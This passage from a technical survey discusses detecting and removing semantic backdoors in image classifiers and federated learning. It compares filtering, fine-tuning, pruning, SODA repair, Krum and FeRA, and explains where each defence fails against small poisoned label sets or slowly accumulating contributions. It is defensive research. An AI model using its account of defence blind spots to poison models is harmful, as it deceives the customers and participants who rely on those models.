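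This check works only while the task stays secret, because a provider that recognises the authority's order can deliver a clean model and keep poisoning other customers' models. For the same reason, a clean verdict on the authority's model is evidence about the provider's other models only if the provider treats all its orders alike.

The authority must also know the training data, so it cannot test a model that a company trained on private images. In that case, someone who has models from two suppliers could compare them with each other. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) describes a score for how well two models agree on an input, and a low score marks the input as suspicious. This method requires no reference pool and works even if both models have backdoors, provided the backdoors are different. But it can detect a backdoor only when the models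 receive an image with the trigger feature.

A high score shows that a model differs from honestly trained ones, but not that anyone poisoned it. A model may also fail the test because its provider stopped training early to save money or misread the instructions. Berta and colleagues reply that such practices harm customers too, so detecting them isn't necessarily a flaw. That is reasonable if the test is used to protect customers, but not if it is used to accuse a provider of sabotage. Berta and colleagues did not add carelessly trained models to their pool to see how they score, but an authority could.

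Even without careless providers, a single alarm is weak evidence. Under the assumptions used for SODA above (equal error rates and 5% of models poisoned), the J of 0.72 on the mixed pool means that an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor only to 24%. If the authority orders three models and all three trigger an alarm, the probability is 92%, provided that the errors are independent and a dishonest provider poisons every order. Careless training would make the errors dependent, because a provider that trains one model carelessly will probably train the others carelessly too.

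The largest uncertainty is how well the results extend to other subtasks. Berta and colleagues tested only backdoors that use inputs outside the main task, and they acknowledge that their experiments cover only a few kinds from the open-ended range of such inputs a provider could choose. Relabeling 30 green cars changes the training data far less than adding 2,500 pictures of fruit, and no published result shows whether a model trained on the relabeled cars would be far enough from the clean models to cross the threshold.

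## Removing the subtask or keeping it out

An evaluator who finds signs of a subtask can reject the model. Someone who has to use the model anyway, or who is still training it, must try to remove the subtask or keep it out. The options depend on whether the defender controls the training data, has only the finished model, or runs the server in federated learning.

### Checking labels in the training data

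If a training set contains green cars labelled "bird", anyone who looks at one will see the error, but 30 such images are hard to find among 50,000. A random sample of 5,000 images would include three on average, and those three would look like ordinary annotation mistakes.

Comparing labels within groups of similar images is more efficient. The defender clusters the images by appearance, much as the attacker did in the work of Jagielski and colleagues, and a program counts the labels in each cluster. If 30 of the 200 images in a cluster of cars have the label "bird", a person has to look at only those 30. Accidental errors are rarely this concentrated. If annotators got 1% of labels wrong at random, a cluster of 200 would contain about two wrong labels.

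The clusters should come from a network trained on other data, because a network trained on the suspect labels may have learned to represent green cars as birds. They also have to be fine enough to separate rare groups. If one cluster holds all 5,000 cars in the training set, 30 false labels make up 0.6% of it, which is less than the assumed rate of accidental errors. None of the studies discussed here tested such a check on a semantic backdoor.

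### Filtering out unusual images

Automatic filters usually treat poisoned images as outliers. A typical filter trains a network on the suspect data, records the network's internal representation of each image, and removes images whose representations are far from those of other images with the same label. Abbasi and colleagues judge such filters effective against many attacks that use patches or false labels.

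The filters work best when the attacker has stamped the same pattern on hundreds of images. Those images share a strong signal that no other image produces, so their representations can form a separate group. Green cars have no such signal, because greenness and wheels also occur in correctly labelled images, and the green cars vary as much as other cars do. Green cars labelled as birds still differ from real birds, so a filter might catch some of them, but it would also remove genuine birds that look unusual.

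Even inserted triggers get past some filters. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues added a trigger to 1.5% of CIFAR-10's training images and gave those images a false label. The trained network classified 86.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 19.9% of test images with the trigger. They then filtered the training data with several methods, retraining after each. Accuracy on images with the trigger stayed at about 20% with Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, and rose to 31% with Spectral Signatures. Inverse Self-Paced Learning restored it to 86.2%, and their own method to 85.1%. All eight of their filtering experiments used inserted triggers.

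### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on these pictures then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. An unaltered training set could plausibly include cats in hats, so there is no reason for a program to flag this one. They also point to natural backdoors like the deer antlers described earlier. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

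This argument applies to a program that has only the training set. A person has outside knowledge of what cars look like, and can see that a green car is not a bird. The hats are harder for a person to catch, because every label is correct.

Filters therefore differ mainly in their assumptions, some of which suit semantic backdoors better than others. A filter that assumes the trigger is small excludes a car's paint. Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. This is plausible for green cars labelled "bird", which don't help a network classify other cars or birds. But a correctly labelled picture of something rare may also do little to improve accuracy on other images.

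Levine and Feizi's method trains separate networks on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, so a few poisoned images can influence only a few votes. With 250 parts, for example, 30 mislabelled cars could affect at most 30 networks. But 30 correctly labelled pictures of an unusual car would also have little influence. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, the method assumes that common features are enough for good accuracy, which they consider unrealistic because networks need rare examples to generalise well. They also note that the method can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned images while keeping competitive accuracy.

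Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the average output, on images with a certain feature, of networks whose training data contained exactly k other images with that feature. The output here is a measure of how clearly the network favours the label given in the data. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such image. To estimate it for features nobody has named, they trained 100,000 networks per experiment, each on a random part of the data, and fitted a linear model of how each training image affects the output for every other. A search then looks for a group of images that strongly support each other's labels.

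Mislabelled green cars might well form such a group, but so might correctly labelled images. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a network quickly learns to recognise it from a few pictures. Their method also removes the 10% of training images with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that means deleting 5,000 images to remove 30 mislabelled cars, so at least 99.4% of the deleted images would be harmless.

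### Why fine-tuning has little to correct

A defender who has only the finished model can fine-tune it (continue training it) on clean images. This works well if the images include correctly labelled green cars, because the model misclassifies them, which makes the loss large. But such cars are rare. If they make up 0.06% of images, a set of 2,500 contains one or two on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the defender's images may lack the trigger feature altogether.

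Fine-tuning on images without the trigger feature changes the poisoned model little, because it is already about as accurate on them as a clean model and the loss is small. In the earlier example, a single neuron computed max(0, a + b − 1) and was active only for an 8 on a blue background. Let v be the weight that connects this neuron to the score for "3". The gradient of the loss with respect to v is the neuron's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to that score. On images without the trigger feature, the neuron's output is 0, so the gradient is 0 and fine-tuning doesn't change v. Real networks spread the rule over neurons that also serve the main task, so fine-tuning can disturb it by accident.

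Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. One common form removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, which would delete the neuron in the example. It works less well when the subtask reuses neurons for "green" and "wheels", because these are active on ordinary images and the main task depends on them.

### SODA's repair

SODA's repair starts from the victim class and target label that its detection step has named. It takes a clean image of the victim class, such as a car, and alters it step by step to maximise

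y_t(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where y_t is the raw score for the target label and the second term keeps pixel values from growing too large. Sun and colleagues made up to 100 such images per network. They hoped that the altered images would contain the trigger feature, though nothing in the procedure guarantees green paint.

SODA then adjusts only the weights connected to the neurons that contribute most to the target label. It minimises

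L₁ − αL₂.

L₁ is the classification loss on the clean and altered images, with the altered ones labelled as the victim class. L₂ is the loss on the altered images when the target label is treated as correct. Subtracting L₂ pushes the network away from the target label, and α controls how strongly.

Sun and colleagues compared this with several existing methods on their 14 poisoned networks. They did not test plain fine-tuning, and the closest method they tested is Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. ANP prunes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in their weights, and DFR retrains only the last layer. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent. The values for NAD, ANP and DFR are the starting values plus the published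 changes.

| Subtask | Before | NAD | ANP | DFR | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car → frog, ResNet18 | 100 / 85 | 71 / 81 | 14 / 84 | 71 / 82 | 0 / 83 |
| Striped wall → truck, ResNet18 | 100 / 86 | 67 / 84 | 67 / 85 | 100 / 84 | 0 / 82 |
| Green car → frog, ResNet50 | 100 / 87 | 29 / 85 | 71 / 87 | 86 / 80 | 0 / 82 |
| Striped wall → truck, ResNet50 | 83 / 88 | 17 / 84 | 67 / 87 | 83 / 85 | 0 / 84 |
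| Dark "turn left" → 20 km/h | 97 / 98 | 7 / 98 | 0 / 93 | 3 / 98 | 0 / 97 |
| Dark "keep left" → end of limit | 90 / 97 | 30 / 97 | 0 / 96 | 100 / 92 | 0 / 97 |
| Striped T-shirt → pullover | 94 / 91 | 11 / 90 | 94 / 91 | 0 / 91 | 0 / 90 |
| Plaid shirt → coat | 98 / 91 | 31 / 91 | 98 / 91 | 93 / 91 | 0 / 88 |
| 8 on blue → 3 | 98 / 98 | 17 / 98 | 0 / 98 | 12 / 98 | 0 / 97 |
| 2 on black → 3 | 100 / 95 | 0 / 99 | 21 / 96 | 5 / 97 | 0 / 97 |
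| Well-lit "A" → "E" | 100 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 96 |
| Poorly lit "Z" → "L" | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 98 |
| Black-and-white brain → Garfield | 100 / 83 | 0 / 67 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 79 | 0 / 81 |
| Kangaroo on grass → face | 100 / 82 | 0 / 72 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 77 | 0 / 80 |

Average attack success was 97% before repair, 34% after NAD, 52% after ANP and 68% after DFR. These three methods and SODA each lowered accuracy by about two or three percentage points on average, so SODA reduced attack success more for a similar loss of accuracy. Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an image only reduced attack success to 92%. MOTH, which increases the separation between classes, also left it at 92% and lowered accuracy by 11 points.

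The backdoor success rates of 0% after SODA are imprecise. With only seven green cars to test, zero successes means that the true rate is below about 35% with 95% confidence. On the ResNet18 network with the green-car subtask, ANP and SODA differ by one photograph. A success rate of 0% also shows only that the network no longer classifies the green cars as frogs; it may still not classify them as cars.

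The larger limitation is that SODA repairs only what it has detected. If it finds no target label, it leaves the network unchanged, and in the tests by Berta and colleagues its detection usually did little better than guessing. SODA also starts its reconstruction from a victim class, which a subtask triggered by lighthouses doesn't have. NAD, ANP and DFR don't need a target label, but a defender without trigger images can't check whether they worked.

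### Limiting contributions in federated learning

The server in federated learning can try to keep the subtask out by changing how it combines contributions. Norm clipping shrinks every contribution whose overall size exceeds a cap. If Lᵢ is participant i's model, G the joint model and S the cap, the server multiplies the change Lᵢ − G by

min(1, S / ‖Lᵢ − G‖).

Clipping updates at a suitable cap stopped model replacement in the digit experiments of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, with almost no loss of accuracy. It was less effective against the aircraft subtask of Wang and colleagues, because small contributions can accumulate over many rounds.

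Adding random noise to the joint model also blurs small shifts, but noise strong enough to suppress the aircraft subtask made the model worse at recognising ordinary aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

Participant-level differential privacy combines clipping and noise so that no single participant can influence the model much. Formally, for every set A of possible models,

P(the model is in A) ≤ e^ε · P′(the model is in A) + δ,

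where P is the probability with a given participant and P′ the probability without that participant, and ε and δ are small numbers that measure the privacy loss. Now let A be the set of models that contain the subtask. If honest training produced such a model 1% of the time, ε were 1 and δ were negligible, one attacker could raise that probability to 2.7% at most. For k attackers the factor grows to e^(kε). With five it is 148, and the guarantee no longer rules out anything.

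The available experiments with this method are the word-prediction tests described earlier, which used a text model, not an image classifier. In those tests, settings strict enough to stop the attack also damaged the main task.

### Choosing among contributions

A server can also discard contributions that differ from the rest. Krum scores each of the n contributions in a round by summing its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the assumed number of attackers. With ten contributions and f = 2, it uses the six nearest neighbours. Krum makes the contribution with the smallest sum the new joint model and discards the others. Multi-Krum averages several contributions with the smallest sums.

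A median rule sets each parameter to the middle of the values participants submit. In the earlier example, where an attacker submitted 3.50 for a parameter and everyone else submitted values near 0.50, the median would stay near 0.50. But the rule also ignores unusual values that come from honest participants' data. In the word-prediction task, median aggregation lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack. That result, too, comes only from a text model.

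Wang and colleagues tested Krum, Multi-Krum, the related geometric median rule and norm clipping on the aircraft subtask, with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. Krum and Multi-Krum largely kept the subtask out when the attacker trained in the ordinary way on mislabelled aircraft, but the geometric median and norm clipping did not. Attackers who knew which defence they faced often defeated it.

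These rules also require the server to examine individual contributions, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Krum also publishes one participant's model as the new joint model, so others may be able to reconstruct part of that participant's data from it.

### Honest participants with unusual data

A rule that rejects unusual contributions also rejects those of honest participants whose data are unusual. Wang and colleagues examined this by dividing the photographs of Southwest aircraft between the attacker and ten honest participants, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected a contribution from any of the eleven during the training run. Multi-Krum occasionally selected one from an honest participant, but only when several of the honest participants with these photographs happened to take part in the same round.

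In a second experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 participants and gave one honest participant 588 additional photographs of aircraft from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled. An attacker contributed aircraft labelled "truck" for 50 rounds. To measure fairness, they divided the joint model's accuracy on the data of the worst-served participant by its accuracy on the data of the best-served one:

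accuracy parity ratio = p_min / p_max.

A ratio of 1 means the model works equally well for everyone. Krum kept the attack success rate low, but it also rejected the participant with the WOW aircraft, so the joint model classified those aircraft poorly and the ratio fell. Without a defence, the ratio was better, but the attacker's subtask got into the model.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of ordinary images and 20% of WOW aircraft. An even share of CIFAR-10 is about 555 images, so WOW aircraft make up more than half of this participant's data, and the model's accuracy on all of that data is 49%. If its accuracy on everyone else's data is 80%, the ratio is 0.61. Accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set would not reflect the problem, because the test set contains no WOW aircraft.

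Noise has a similar effect without targeting particular participants. As Wang and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest aircraft fell more than accuracy on the ordinary test set. A model has few examples of a rare group to learn from, so a small disturbance can erase what it has learned about that group.

Wang and colleagues' other experiments showed that the attack is weaker when honest participants hold correctly labelled images of Southwest aircraft. Rejecting these participants therefore also creates a security problem, because the server loses the data that would counteract the attacker's false label.

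### Newer defences

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) proposes FeRA, a defence that reduces the influence of suspicious participants without excluding them. The server runs each submitted model on 64 images of its own and measures how much the model's internal representations differ from the joint model's. Obioma and colleagues expect these differences to vary unusually little in malicious models, because a backdoor must work reliably from round to round. FeRA flags a participant if the differences vary little, the model's parameters align poorly with the joint model's, and the model closely resembles another participant's. A separate test flags unusually large differences. The server multiplies flagged contributions by 0.1.

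They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of whom were malicious. Ten participants took part in each round. The table shows the results for Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack.

| Defence | Treatment of contributions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all | 88.7% | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps those close together | 87.1% | 75.9% | 84.3% |
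| FoolsGold | Reduces those that resemble each other over time | 86.5% | 81.3% | 74.1% |
| DeepSight | Groups them by the models' internal behaviour | 85.9% | 81.9% | 46.9% |
| FLAME | Removes outlying groups, adds noise | 87.9% | 84.6% | 13.8% |
| FLTrust | Compares them with training on trusted images | 88.4% | 86.2% | 9.7% |
| RLR | Adjusts the learning rate for each parameter | 79.3% | 77.8% | 2.8% |
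| FeRA | Reduces flagged ones to a tenth | 88.4% | 87.6% | 0.9% |

Multi-Krum did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that up to four of the ten participants in a round could be malicious, while Wang and colleagues had a single attacker in every tenth round. FLAME's result doesn't hold for every semantic trigger, since it hardly affected the blue-hat backdoor in the 2026 tests by Herath and colleagues, who did not test FeRA.

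Obioma and colleagues also varied how unevenly the data were distributed across participants. FeRA kept the edge-case attack's success rate below 2.2% throughout, but some pixel-pattern attacks reached 16% to 19% when participants' data differed most. The paper reports a 0.00% attack success rate for every defence when there is no attack, which looks more like a placeholder than a measurement of clean models.

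FeRA reduces the unfairness to honest participants, since one flagged by mistake keeps a tenth of the normal influence. Mistakes may be common, though. Its main test flags participants who are in the lower half on two measures and the top 40% on a third. If these measures were unrelated among honest participants, the test would flag 10% of them in every round. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over ordinary images, so they can't show whether a participant with images of rare aircraft would be worse off.

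### What each defender can do

| Defender's access | Usable measures | Cost | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, before training | Compare labels within clusters; have people inspect suspicious groups | An independently trained network and human time | Trigger features that the clusters don't separate; tampering with the training code or the finished model |
| Training data and large computing resources | Filter outliers or unusually strong features, then retrain | From one extra training run to 100,000; loss of genuine rare images | Small groups of genuine images with false labels; no filter discussed here was tested on them |
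| Finished model and clean images without the trigger feature | NAD, pruning, SODA's repair | Correctly labelled images (5% of the training set for SODA); about two or three points of accuracy | Subtasks that SODA fails to detect; partial removal, which the defender cannot measure |
| Finished model and correctly labelled images of a suspected feature | Measure the error, fine-tune on these images, test on others | Collecting enough photographs for both steps | Subtasks with any other trigger feature |
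| Query access only | Reject the model or obtain another | Replacing the model | Everything the defender's test images don't trigger |
| Federated server that sees individual contributions | Clipping, Krum or Multi-Krum, FLAME, FeRA | Less privacy; lower accuracy for participants with rare data | Subtasks that build up slowly; attacks by a large share of participants |
| Federated server that sees only the combined contribution | Noise on the joint model | Lower accuracy, especially on rare groups | Subtasks strong enough to survive the noise; who contributed them |
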